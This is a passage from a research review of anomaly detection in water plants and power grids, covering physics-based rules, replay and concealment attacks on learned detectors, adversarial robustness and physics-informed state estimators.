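Their comparison with other detectors is harder to accept because it mixes two measures. It compares their incident-based recall of 81% on SWaT with figures of 71% and 79% for the rules of Feng and colleagues, but the corresponding WADI figures for those rules are the shares of attack seconds in the table above.

*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites a much lower count for SWaT, from an audit by Cho and colleagues in which mined invariants flagged 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. Some of the missed attacks targeted stages without suitable meters, and others stayed within normal operational noise. The difference between 16 and 29 probably reflects different rules as well as different scoring, but missing sensors limit any set of rules.

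*PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) uses a language model to do more of an engineer's work. The model receives a short description of the plant and a year of normal data, proposes physical relations, checks how well each one fits, and revises them. The finished detector consists of about twenty formulas and runs without the language model. The paper tests it on BATADAL, a benchmark of simulated hourly data from a town's water network.

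With Claude Opus 5.5 as the designer, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.88 on the test attacks, compared with 0.50 for the best of six statistical and neural detectors. About one in nine flagged hours was a false alarm. F1 fell by 0.28 when the model had to write the formulas without seeing data, so its general knowledge of pumps and tanks was not enough by itself. When the model saw the data but not the signal names, F1 was still 0.86.

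The advantage comes from choosing quantities that hardly vary. A tank's level changes a lot every day as people use water, so a detector that has learned the general pattern does not flag a moderately false level. The pressure that a pump adds at a given flow is nearly constant, so the same error stands out.

### Replayed recordings

A replay attack feeds the control room genuine readings from an earlier period. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the data appeared normal to the user (Das, Werth and Morris, 2025, *A Convolutional Neural Network-LSTM Based Physical Sensor Anomaly Detector*).

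Replayed readings pass range limits because they were normal values when recorded, and they pass balance checks because they were all true at the same moment. They also contain the right amount of noise, so a test for readings that fit too well does not catch them. An autoregressive model may detect the jump where the recording begins, but after that each value follows naturally from the last.

Replayed readings do not respond to current changes in the process. Suppose the replayed data shows a tank filling when the controller closes the inlet valve and the outlet pump is running. The real level must fall, so a process model that uses the live commands raises an alarm if the reported level keeps rising. Abshari and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a flow meter repeats old values and its readings no longer have their usual relation to the tank level.

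Live readings from neighbouring sensors also reveal a replayed recording. In one BATADAL attack, the replayed pressure readings of a pumping station disagreed with the live readings of another station on the same supply main. The formulas that Opus wrote kept the alarm on for 99% of this attack on average, compared with 17% for the best of the other six detectors. The same formulas kept the alarm on for only 19% of another attack, which changed a tank level reading only on its way to a controller. The level reported to the monitoring system stayed in its normal band.

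Das and colleagues built this kind of comparison into the controllers. In their simulated oil terminal, twelve controllers share readings directly, and each predicts its neighbours' readings. The system detected several manipulations that involved more than one sensor. It can also detect a sensor that someone tampered with before installation, which a monitor that only inspects network traffic would miss.

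If an attacker replays old readings from every sensor, there are no live readings to compare them with. For this case, control engineers have proposed watermarking, in which the controller adds a small, unpredictable variation to its commands and checks that the readings reflect it. Replayed readings won't reflect the current variation. Azzam and colleagues caution that a variation strong enough to detect also disturbs the process, which may be unacceptable in a safety-critical plant. Watermarking also fails if the attacker can observe the variation and add its expected effect to the false readings.

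### From one plant to another

Almost all of these results come from a few test plants, most of them for water. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026) argues that this is a serious problem because two industrial systems are rarely identical. Researchers in different industries work largely apart, favour complex methods without much justification and seldom test a method outside the setting it was developed for. Wolsing developed a common data format so that one detector can run on data from different kinds of plant. The thesis found that simple detectors can be effective, and that combining several improves detection and reduces false alarms.

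Published scores support the concern about transfer. Abshari and colleagues list F1 scores for neural detectors that fell between SWaT and WADI, from 85% to 43% for USAD and from 77% to 37% for MAD-GAN, although another detector, NSIBF, scored about 90% on both testbeds. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues ran USAD on the BATADAL test data, where it scored 27%, but differences in set-up make that figure only roughly comparable.

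These comparisons are an easier test than real transfer because researchers retrained each detector on normal data from the new plant. A detector moved to another plant without retraining would presumably do worse, if it worked at all, since the sensors, tank sizes and schedules would all differ.

Physical rules have the same limitation. Conservation of mass holds everywhere, but the formula for a particular tank depends on its area, pipes and pumps. The procedure for writing the rules can move between plants. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues report that one design session with Opus took 194 seconds on average, and an engineer can replace a single formula after a change in the plant without redoing the rest. But they have shown this on only one network, and did not test how the formulas should change when the plant changes.

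## Whether physical constraints protect learned detectors

Range limits, the residual test or process rules usually run alongside learned detectors, so an attacker who alters readings to mislead the model must also satisfy those checks. Image recognition has no comparable checks. Some researchers argue that most alterations that would mislead a model are physically impossible, so results from attacks on image models overstate the danger to these detectors. Others reply that an attacker needs only one usable alteration and that many remain physically possible.

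### What a balance equation leaves open

At the junction with three current meters, the residual test and a learned detector can disagree. Suppose line 2 normally carries about 60% of the incoming current, and the detector flags readings that put its share above 70%. The true currents are 100, 60 and 40 amperes, and an attacker reports 100, 75 and 25. These readings balance, so they pass the residual test, but the detector flags them. Lowering only reading 2 to 69 would satisfy the detector but leave an imbalance of 6 amperes, which would fail the residual test. Readings of 100, 70 and 30 pass both.

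If an attacker controls *c* readings linked by *k* independent equations, they can still change the readings in *c* − *k* independent directions without violating any equation. At the junction, three readings and one equation leave two such directions.

Engineers add a learned detector to catch readings that balance but still look unusual. An attacker can often make such readings look more usual without upsetting the balance, so balance equations can't make a useful learned detector immune to evasion. A detector that reacted only to imbalance would be immune, but it would duplicate the residual test. Balance equations can still make evasion harder. In the example, the attacker had to reduce the overstatement on line 2 from 15 amperes to 10. Neural networks draw much less regular boundaries than a 70% rule, so a far smaller change may be enough to mislead one.

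### Network traffic and phishing pages

Two studies from one group at Pennsylvania State University seem to support opposite views on whether constraints protect learned detectors. Both use data in which some combinations of values cannot occur, though neither involves a physical process.

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, trained neural networks to sort records of network traffic into harmless traffic and several kinds of intrusion. The constraints came from communication protocols. For example, some packet flags exist only in TCP, so a record of UDP traffic that contains them is impossible. The researchers derived these rules from the training records, allowing a value with a given protocol if the two appeared together at least once. Their attack changed a few influential features of each record, then adjusted others to keep the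 record within the rules. More than 95% of the altered records got the classification the attacker wanted, about the same share as in comparison tests on images, where no such rules applied.

The researchers also tested attackers who could change only some of the features. On a dataset with 41 features, the success rate began to fall once the attacker controlled only about 12. With five features chosen at random, it was just under 50%, so the 95% figure does not apply to such an attacker. The test used only 317 records that the model had classified with particular confidence, so the rate on ordinary records could well be higher.

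The models were also weak before any attack, with accuracies of 77% and 75% on the two traffic datasets. In one run, the model classified 2,532 of 6,416 unaltered intrusion records (39%) as harmless. Sheatsley and colleagues were surprised that changing three features could sometimes mislead a model on more than 80% of the test records, and they partly blamed skewed data in which certain values occur almost only in harmless traffic. They did not send any altered traffic over a network, so we can't conclude that an intrusion would still have worked just because its altered record satisfies the constraints.

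The second study, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021), used one of the same traffic datasets, reduced to 11 features, and a set of phishing and legitimate web pages with 10 features. The software started with every possible logical rule of a certain form and deleted each rule that any genuine record broke, leaving 5,330 rules for the traffic and 1,995 for the web pages.

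The main attack was projected gradient descent, a standard method from image research that adjusts all the features in many small steps and ignores the rules. Up to 82% of the resulting examples broke at least one rule. The researchers then ran a program that tried to repair the examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. On the phishing data, this restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy.

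The scoring contributed to that result. The researchers counted an example as correctly classified if the program could not repair it, because a vigilant system could discard such an example. About 40% of the phishing examples could not be repaired, so much of the recovered accuracy may have come from the rule check rather than from the model. But the rules also weakened the examples. When the attack took only a few steps, the program could repair most of its output, and the model then classified many of the repaired examples correctly.

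The two results are compatible because the 2020 attacker followed the rules while altering each record, whereas the main attacker in 2021 ignored them and the researchers enforced them afterwards. For the 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues also wrote an attack that changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for the standard method, and the program could repair almost all of them.

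The constraints also differed. The 2020 rules mostly tied single features to a protocol, which left a lot of freedom, especially in TCP traffic. The 2021 rules linked combinations of only 10 or 11 features, but enforcing them at every step of an attack sometimes limited the permitted changes to small, isolated regions around the original record. Tighter rules protect more, but they also reject more genuine data. Rules learned from the 2021 training records rejected 1.7% of the genuine traffic records and 0.45% of the genuine web pages set aside for testing.

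### A simulated grid and a water plant

Li and colleagues tested physical constraints directly in 2020, with an attacker who controls only some of the sensors and cannot see the defender's model.

The first test used a simulated 39-bus grid with 46 readings of line flows. The detector distinguished genuine from false readings with 98.3% accuracy. The false readings already passed the residual test, and the attacker's further changes had to keep them passing. After these changes, the detector caught 14.4%, 4.3% and 28.1% of the false data when the attacker controlled 10, 13 and 15 readings, respectively. The 98.3% comes from a mixture of genuine and false readings and the later figures from false readings alone, so they are not strictly comparable, but this difference could hardly account for so large a drop.

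The second test used data from SWaT, the water treatment testbed in Singapore. The attacker altered up to seven flow meters, whose readings had to satisfy inequalities instead of exact equations. One meter could not exceed another upstream of it, two others had to agree within a tolerance, and so did two sums of flows. The testbed's managers confirmed these conditions, and all the normal records met them. The detector was 97.2% accurate on ordinary test data, but it caught between 1% and 2.3% of the altered readings.

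For comparison, Li and colleagues gave another attacker full access to the model and every sensor, with no physical constraints. The detector caught none of that attacker's readings on either system. The last column of the table gives the total size of the constrained attacker's changes as a share of the unconstrained attacker's. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| System | Readings altered | Caught by the detector | Size relative to the unconstrained attack |
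|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10 | 14.4% | 45% |
| Grid | 13 | 4.3% | 57% |
| Grid | 15 | 28.1% | 114% |
| Water plant | 2 | 1.3% | 10% |
| Water plant | 5 | 2.3% | 12% |
| Water plant | 7 | 1.1% | 10% |

In the water plant, the constraints cut the size of the false changes by about 90% but did almost nothing to help the detector notice them. Li and colleagues attribute the small size to the tight relations among the flow meters. On the grid, the equations limited the changes much less, and not at all with 15 readings. Controlling more sensors did not reliably make the attack harder to detect on either system, because each extra sensor also adds relations that the attack must satisfy.

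Secrecy offered little protection. On the grid, hiding the defender's model helped somewhat, since the detector caught at most 8.1% of the false data when the attacker could also see the model. Hiding the other sensors' readings from an attacker without the model did not help, and the detector caught more when that attacker could see all the readings. Attackers on the grid also had enough time to compute each alteration, which took 0.13 to 0.21 seconds, because ordinary telemetry sends a reading every two to four seconds.

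The water result is weaker evidence about sabotage than it might seem. The SWaT recordings include real attacks on the plant, but Li and colleagues made their false readings by adding random noise to normal ones, so their detector learned to recognise noise. An attacker who wants to overflow a tank has to keep reporting a particular false reading for some time, and changes a tenth of the usual size might be too small to do that.

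Their comparison with an earlier concealment method shows what an explicit physical check adds. That method, by Alessandro Erba and others, uses a neural network trained on normal data to make false readings resemble ordinary ones. On the grid, all of its output got past the learned detector, but the residual test would have caught more than 90% of it because those readings violated the power equations.

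### Detectors that learn only from normal data

Many water plants have no equivalent of the residual test, so the learned model has to learn the physical relations from data. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tests autoencoders trained on normal data. The attacker has already disturbed the plant and alters the readings on their way to the monitoring system to hide the disturbance.

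The tests covered BATADAL, a simulated town water network with 43 signals, and WADI, a water distribution testbed with 82. When attackers did not try to conceal the attack, the detector's recall (the share of attack time it flags) was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

Replaying old readings from every sensor reduced recall to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI. When the attacker could replay only some of the sensors, the recorded readings conflicted with the live ones. In the main BATADAL test, recall rose above 0.60, higher than with no concealment, and fell only when the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 signals. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the signals, but their other results don't fully support this. Replaying three or more well-chosen signals lowered recall on WADI, and replaying only the sensors attached to one controller reduced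 it to 0.36 on BATADAL.

Attackers who took the learned relations into account did better when they could alter only a few sensors. An attacker who knew the detector cut recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering 4 of the 82 signals. The table gives recall when the attacker could alter only the signals of a single controller.

| Dataset | No concealment | Replay | Attacker who does not know the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
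|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

An attacker who did not know the detector still needed records of normal operation, but 16 hours of them were enough to reduce recall to 0.24 on WADI when the attacker controlled all the signals. The same alterations worked on BATADAL against two other neural detectors with different designs. Erba and colleagues also ran the attack on a physical testbed to show that the computation could keep up with a working plant.

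The relations these detectors learned from data did constrain a careless attacker, as the failed replays on BATADAL show. But the relations were only approximate, and an attacker with similar data could learn much the same approximation.

### Readings that no working plant would produce

A cruder test is whether detectors trained on plant data have learned any physics at all. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) begins by reviewing nine published detectors, including those of Urbina and Feng, and sorts them by three properties of genuine readings. Spatial consistency means that different sensors agree with one another, and temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from the last. The third property is statistical consistency, such as having the usual average and spread. All nine detectors check at least one of the three, explicitly or implicitly.

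They then tested four detectors that do not use an explicit physical model. The false signals were constant readings at each sensor's average value, random values with the right average and spread, and replayed recordings. The simulated attacker knew neither the physics of the plant nor the alarm thresholds.

Most of these values are normal on their own, so a range limit would not catch them, but they are impossible in context. A tank level cannot stay exactly at its average while a pump empties the tank, and it cannot jump at random from one reading to the next. Three of the four detectors were still vulnerable. Constant values alone could reduce recall to 0.0, probably because sensors often hold steady in normal operation and the detectors had learned to treat steady readings as normal. Erba and Tippenhauer note that a person could spot such signals.

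The fourth detector resisted the attacks, and the researchers attributed its resilience to the consistency properties it checked. This suggests that the weakness comes from what a detector compares, rather than from learning itself. High benchmark scores are also less reassuring, because the three vulnerable detectors had originally performed well on recorded attacks that did not include signals this simple. A basic mass-balance formula would have done better on the frozen tank level, because it predicts a change whenever inflow and outflow differ.

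### The residual test as an obstacle

Power grids have a much stronger physical check than most water plants, and for a while it stopped attacks borrowed from image research. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe how this changed in an August 2026 report for an IEEE task force. Early studies used methods such as the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error.

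Their report compares this method's effect on an image classifier and a detector of false grid data. On images, the success rate rose quickly as the changes grew, while a standard measure of visual similarity fell only slightly. On grid data, the success rate stayed low while the residual climbed steadily, and the residual test raised an alarm before the changes were large enough to mislead the detector reliably.

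The three-meter junction shows why. Suppose the method changes each reading by the same amount *s*, up or down. The imbalance is reading 1 minus readings 2 and 3, so its change is a sum of three terms, each +*s* or −*s*. That sum is always ±*s* or ±3*s*, so the alteration always unbalances a junction that was in balance. A grid has many balance equations, and one alteration can violate many of them at once.

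This protection depended on attackers ignoring the physics. In 2020, the grid test by Li and colleagues showed in simulation that altered readings could stay consistent with the grid's equations and pass both the residual test and the learned detector. Later methods, some based on a stronger technique from image research, do the same. By 2026, a defender could no longer count on the residual test to stop an adversarial example.

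The attacker must still preserve the purpose of the original false data. In image recognition, an attack succeeds once the classifier gives the wrong answer. On a grid, the extra change that hides the false data from the detector may also cancel part of the false data's effect. Researchers measure how well that effect survives using the change of attack intensity, which is close to one when the effect is preserved. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, studies generally find lower values for attacks that succeed more often.

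In the earlier example, the attacker had to reduce the false 15 amperes to 10 to get under the detector's 70% limit. A 65% limit would have forced a reduction to 5. A learned detector can therefore limit the harm even when an attacker gets past it, much as a range limit does. But a stricter detector also flags more genuine readings, and this protection is weaker if the model has irregularities that let a small change reverse its classification.

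### Defences against an informed attacker

Developers have tried several ways to make the models themselves harder to mislead. The best known is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered examples along with their correct labels. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters *w* to minimise the average error on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the error under the worst permitted change:

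min over *w* of the average of [ max over *r* of L(f(z + r), y) ]

Here L measures the error, f is the model with parameters *w*, z is a set of readings, y is its correct label and r is a change within a chosen limit. If the limit allows changes that physics rules out, training effort goes to inputs that the residual test would remove anyway. If r covers only the manipulation method used in training, the model may still be vulnerable to others.

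Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered data, as *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) points out. Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not apply to autoencoders trained only on normal data, because the defender has no attack examples to train on. The defender could generate some, but the detector would then lose its main attraction, which was that it learned from normal data alone.

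Other defences leave the training data unchanged. Gradient masking hides how the model's output responds to small changes in its input, information that many attacks rely on. Input transformations process the readings before they reach the model, to remove small alterations. One detector for grid data adds random padding to its input so that an attacker cannot know exactly what the network will receive. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* classes all three as static defences that a sophisticated attacker can get around. In published tests, adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design the alteration to defeat it, have bypassed several such defences.

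Zografopoulos and colleagues think grids are especially exposed to adaptive attackers because monitoring runs for years, which gives an intruder time to watch the detector, probe it and learn its behaviour. The probing part of this argument is weaker than the rest, since Erba and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot query a plant's detector because a failed attempt could raise the alarm. But the attackers in the tests by Li and colleagues didn't need to probe, because a substitute model trained on similar data was good enough. Limiting access to historical readings may therefore matter as much as hiding the detector.

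The main alternative is to keep changing the detector. In 2025, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* proposed a pool of neural networks, trained on different datasets and continually updated, that jointly flag suspicious readings. This extends moving target defence from the grid to the model. It relies on the observation that an alteration designed for one model often fails on another.

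Evidence for that observation is mixed. In the 2020 study of network traffic, Sheatsley and colleagues found that examples made to fool one neural network also misled others of the same type 73% of the time on average. Those networks had the same design and were trained on different parts of the same dataset, so they probably had similar weaknesses.

Voting among models helps only when most of them are likely to resist an alteration, so the defender has to make them deliberately different. Suppose five models decide by majority vote. If an alteration misleads each model independently with a probability of 30%, it misleads the majority only 16% of the time. If the probability is 73%, it misleads the majority 87% of the time, and the vote is worse than a single model. Real models also tend to fail together, which makes the benefit of voting smaller than this calculation suggests.

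In simulations on standard test grids, the pool detected adversarial false data with an accuracy of up to 94.2%. When the operator also changed the reactances of some lines, accuracy rose above 99%. The two measures complement each other because changing reactances makes false data prepared for the old grid inconsistent with the new one, while the pool makes the detector less predictable. Reactance changes alone could also expose adversarial false data, but they had to be large and therefore expensive. Combining the measures required only moderate changes and reduced the computing needed to maintain the pool.

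Each reactance change also alters what normal readings look like, so the operator has to retrain the detectors. If the operator changed reactances hourly, as Lakshminarayana and Yau suggested, retraining would become routine. The 2025 paper proposes fast retraining methods for this reason. Until a detector is retrained, it could mistake the operator's own change for an attack.

Zografopoulos and colleagues call moving target defence promising against adaptive attackers. Their recommendation is not fully independent, since two of the three researchers who designed the model pool also worked on the task force's report. The 2025 paper cites earlier work showing that model pools remain vulnerable to some threats. The hardest attacker to defend against is one who knows how the defender trains the models, because every replacement comes from the same procedure. Against such an attacker, frequent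 updates help only if the new models have different weaknesses from the old ones.

Physical constraints could also support defences that do not depend on secrecy. Some methods can prove that a network's prediction stays the same for every input within a given distance of the original. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues suggested combining such guarantees with constraints but left this to future work. Their own models had no added protection, so the accuracy they recovered came from the constraints alone.

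## Learned state estimators with physics in their training

A learned detector only decides whether to raise an alarm, but a learned estimator produces the voltages and angles that operators act on, so errors caused by false readings directly distort their view of the grid. Researchers have tried to make learned estimators more reliable by including the power equations in their training.

### From injections to voltages

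In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) built a typical example for the 118-bus test grid. The neural network takes the real and reactive power injection at every bus, 236 readings, and returns the voltage magnitude and angle at each bus. The researchers trained it on simulated snapshots of the grid for which they knew the true state. After each batch, the software calculates a loss, which measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts the network to reduce it.

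In an ordinary network, the loss contains only the data error, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true states. A physics-informed network adds a penalty:

loss = data error + λ × physics error

The physics error measures how badly the outputs violate the power equations, and λ sets how much that counts. For real power, the equation at bus *i* is

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ))

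Here G and B describe the electrical connections, and the sum runs over bus *i* and its neighbours. A similar equation gives the reactive power.

The penalty matters because small errors in the estimated state can produce large errors in the calculated power flow. If a line has a reactance of 0.1 per unit on a 100 MVA base and a true angle difference of three degrees, an estimate of two degrees adds little to the data error but lowers the calculated flow from 52 to 35 megawatts.

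Designs differ in what the physics error compares. In *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, it compares currents calculated from the estimated voltages with currents calculated from the true voltages. This is the data error in another form, with extra weight on differences between neighbouring buses. If the estimates at both ends of a line are 0.005 per unit too high, the calculated current is still right, but if one is 0.005 too high and the other 0.005 too low, the current on a line with a reactance of 0.1 is off by 0.1 per unit.

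The 2026 network also estimates the injections, and its penalty compares these estimates with the injections implied by the voltages and angles it estimates. Falas and colleagues chose this design so that the network would not reproduce noise in the readings. The penalty therefore compares the network's outputs only with one another, and it can be zero when they describe a physically possible state that is not the grid's actual state.

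### What the penalty can secure

The penalty pushes the network towards outputs that fit the equations, but it cannot establish that the inputs are true. Physics gives little help in checking the inputs in this design, because a 118-bus grid has 235 unknowns and the 236 injection readings exceed that by only one. Almost any moderately altered set of injections therefore corresponds to some possible state, as long as generation, consumption and losses still balance.

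Any resistance to false injections must therefore come mostly from the training examples. The network has learned which states are usual and may return an estimate close to one of them when its inputs are unusual. This reduces the error if the inputs are false but increases it if the grid really is in an unusual state. Suppose a bus is at 1.00 per unit and false injections describe a grid in which it is at 1.04. An estimate of 1.01 is wrong by only 0.01. If the bus really were at 1.04, the same injections would produce the same estimate, which would be wrong by 0.03. The two errors always add up to at least the distance between the two states. This limit is the counterpart of the residual test's detectability limit, and an estimator can overcome it only with other, genuine readings.

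The penalty does not guarantee even that the network's outputs satisfy the equations, because it acts only during training and nothing corrects a violation once the network is in service. Azam and colleagues built a correction into the network. Their network first predicts a state and its uncertainty. A final layer then adjusts the state in three steps to fit the readings while satisfying the power balance exactly at buses with no generation or consumption, whose injections an attacker cannot falsify.

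They compared this design with two classical estimators, weighted least squares and least absolute value. The latter sums the sizes of the misfits instead of their squares, so gross errors influence it less. They also tested a neural network with an ordinary physics penalty and one without physics. The table shows typical errors in voltage magnitude (in thousandths of a per unit) and in line loading (in percentage points) on a 14-bus network and on one phase of a 258-bus feeder.

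| Estimator | Voltage, 14 buses | Line loading, 14 buses | Voltage, 258 buses | Line loading, 258 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted least squares | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Least absolute value | 2.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Network without physics | 3.6 | 20.3 | 9.0 | 168 |
| Network with penalty | 2.9 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 22.3 |
| Network with built-in balance | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The penalty made line loadings far more realistic than those of the network without physics, but both classical estimators did better. An operator who relied on the penalty-trained network for the larger feeder could easily see an overload that did not exist, or miss a real one. The comparison may somewhat understate what the penalty can do, since the researchers used a default weight of 0.5 for it. The errors in the readings were random, so the table does not show how any of these estimators would perform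 on deliberately falsified readings.

Other evidence on whether a penalty helps is mixed. In *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, adding a power-balance penalty changed the voltage error by 0.0001 per unit on average over five training runs, well within the variation between runs. The penalty had a tiny weight and was applied only in a final stage of training, so a heavier one might have had more effect. But training on the physics alone gave errors at least a hundred times larger.

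All the models in that comparison also had errors 3 to 11 times larger on feeders they had not seen in training. The power equations hold on every feeder, so a network that had learned to apply them should have done better. The models had probably learned a good deal about the feeders they were trained on instead.

*Dynamic State Estimation from Sparse PMUs via Physics-Informed Graph Neural Operators* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares built-in and penalised physics on a harder problem, following the angles and speeds of all the generators in a grid from phasor measurements at a few of them. The relevant physics is the swing equations, which describe how a generator speeds up or slows down when the power it receives differs from the power it delivers. The network either satisfies these equations exactly or is penalised for violating them, with a learned correction for errors in the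 grid model. The optional correction is useful because a built-in equation with a wrong coefficient forces the output to be wrong.

The network learns from simulated measurements without being shown the true states. When there are several phasor units, training hides one unit's readings from the input but still scores the network on how well it reproduces them. On the 118-bus system, the network was faster and more accurate than a classical method that repeatedly fits a recent window of data to the exact equations. On the smallest system, carefully tuned Kalman smoothers, which combine a model's predictions with the measurements, were better when the grid model had large errors.

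### Random errors

In *Physics-Aware Neural Networks for Distribution System State Estimation*, Zamzam and Sidiropoulos (2019) put physics into the layout of the neural network instead of the loss. Each bus has its own group of artificial neurons, connected only to the groups of neighbouring buses, so in a neural network with four layers a reading can influence estimates at most four lines away.

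They tested this on a 37-bus feeder by adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to one phasor unit's voltage readings. The neural network's estimates suffered only near that unit, while the classical estimate was badly wrong everywhere. However, the classical method was already doing poorly without the corruption. In one set-up, its average squared error was 0.58, compared with 0.0013 for the neural network. The corruption was also extreme. If the noise is in per unit, a simple range limit would have discarded nearly all of those readings before either estimator used them.

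Kundacina, Cosovic and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Nonlinear State Estimation in Electric Power Systems using Graph Neural Networks*, randomly altered five neighbouring readings in each test sample. Their network's mean squared error was 0.00013, about an eighth of the classical solver's 0.00103. They had trained the network to imitate that solver on uncorrupted data, so its estimates stayed closer to normal solutions when readings were altered. But they report no residual test for the classical solver. Their grids had more than two readings per unknown, so a control room using such a test would have had a good chance of finding and removing the altered readings.

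The 2025 paper by the Falas group came closer to deliberate manipulation. The researchers raised the injection readings at one bus by 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and left the others unchanged. The physics-informed network's error was up to 93% lower than that of an equivalent network without physics on the 14-bus grid, and up to 76% lower on the 118-bus grid.

The physics-informed network already had some of this advantage with ordinary readings. On the 118-bus grid, it was up to 83% more accurate with ordinary readings, and false readings did not widen its lead. On the 14-bus grid, its lead grew from 57% to 93%. The false readings were also a simple kind, because changing one bus alone leaves generation and consumption out of balance.

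The most realistic set of grids is in the October 2025 study by Za'ter and Hodge (2025), *Learning a Generalized Model for Substation Level Voltage Estimation in Distribution Networks*. They used synthetic models of distribution networks in the San Francisco Bay Area, trained one graph network on twelve substations and kept three others for testing. The network estimates only voltage magnitudes, from as few as 1% of the possible voltage readings. Its penalty uses a simplified relation between the voltages at the two ends of a line:

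Vᵢ² − Vⱼ² ≈ 2 (R P + X Q)

R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, and P and Q are the real and reactive power it carries. With R = 0.01, X = 0.02, P = 0.5 and Q = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.018. If the sending-end voltage is 1.00 per unit, the receiving-end voltage should be about 0.991. Estimates of 1.00 and 0.97 would incur a penalty.

To simulate an attack, Za'ter and Hodge added random noise and a constant bias to at most 6% of the readings, chosen at random each time. The errors of all four models rose, least for the new network and an older physics-informed graph network, and most for the two purely statistical models, a linear regression and a random forest. Za'ter and Hodge attribute the difference to the physics, which they say helps the models reject inconsistent readings. That is plausible, but both graph networks also used the layout of the grid, so the physics penalty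 may explain only part of the difference.

The paper describes the result as an upper bound on the model's resilience to adversarial attacks. That description is right because random alterations usually contradict nearby readings, whereas coordinated ones need not.

### Chosen errors

A chosen error can do much more harm than a random one of the same size. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched for the inputs on which a learned power flow model made its worst errors on a 14-bus grid. The voltage errors reached 0.08 per unit, while a normal operating range of 0.95 to 1.05 extends only 0.05 from nominal. Parker also searched for the smallest change to a training example that would produce a chosen bad result, and found that changing the voltage at one bus by 0.04 per unit was enough. A bus at 1.00 would still be within the normal range after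 that change.

Parker's inputs need not be false. Parker measures the model's errors against exact solutions of the power equations for the same inputs, so the model would make the same errors if the grid really were in those conditions. Random tests are unlikely to find such inputs, which may occupy only a small part of the input range.

One response is adversarial training. *Gauss-Newton Unrolled Neural Networks and Data-driven Priors for Regularized PSSE with Robustness* (Yang, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2020) turns the repeated steps of the classical solver into the layers of a network and lets training adjust the numbers in each step. The network is trained on adversarially altered readings, with a penalty on large alterations. On the 118-bus grid, its voltage estimates under such alterations were closer to the true values than those of three other networks.

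The same procedure produced the alterations in training and in the test, which favours the network that trained on them. The alterations also did not have to fit the power equations, so a residual test might have caught many of them. Falas and colleagues instead trained only on clean data and tested on manipulations that the network had never seen. They argue that engineers cannot cover every possible attack in training, because real attacks are rare, unsafe to stage and too varied.

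### A test with physically consistent false states

Falas and colleagues trained on 14,822 clean snapshots of the 118-bus grid, with random measurement noise. They tested on six sets of about 3,700 manipulated snapshots, covering three areas of 16, 12 and 10 buses, each under looser and stricter rules for hiding the manipulation. The simulated attacker knows the grid model and can change readings on their way to the control centre.

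Under both sets of rules, the false readings had to describe a grid state that satisfied the AC equations within limits:

- Voltages in the false state stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit.
- The residual at each bus stayed below 95% of the largest one seen in normal operation.
- Total power in the area changed by hardly anything, and the power exchanged with the rest of the grid by no more than about 3%.
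- Buses without generation or consumption kept an injection of zero.

The stricter rules also required the residual at each bus to stay close to its original value, usually within 5%. They are probably the better model of a hidden manipulation, because the looser rules apply to each bus separately, and a test that sums the residuals of all the buses might still raise an alarm if many were near their limits at once.

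The researchers' main interest was how to weigh the data error against the physics error. A fixed λ is hard to choose because the sizes of the errors change during training. Their loss has four parts, for real power, reactive power, voltage and angle, and each part has its own adjustable number *s*:

Σ (½ e^(−2s) × error + s)

The factor e^(−2s) is the weight on that part. The sum is smallest when the weight equals one divided by the part's error, so each weight tends towards that value. An error of 0.01 gives a weight of 100, and an error of 1 gives a weight of 1, so a part with naturally small numbers still counts. The added *s* stops the software from reducing the loss by setting every weight to zero. An extra penalty applies if the physics parts together have less weight than the data parts.

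The physics parts had more weight for about the first 20 of the 100 passes through the training data. After that the data parts had more, and the ratio of physics weight to data weight settled around 0.38. The researchers compared this scheme with fixed weights tuned by an automatic search, and with frozen weights, which were copied from the end of the first training run and kept constant throughout a second. The table gives the average error in the estimated state, measured against the true state, with errors in voltage (per unit) and angle (presumably radians) weighted equally.

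| Rules for the false data | Area | Learned weights | Fixed weights | Frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0047 | 0.0067 |
| Looser | 2 | 0.0068 | 0.0081 | 0.0133 |
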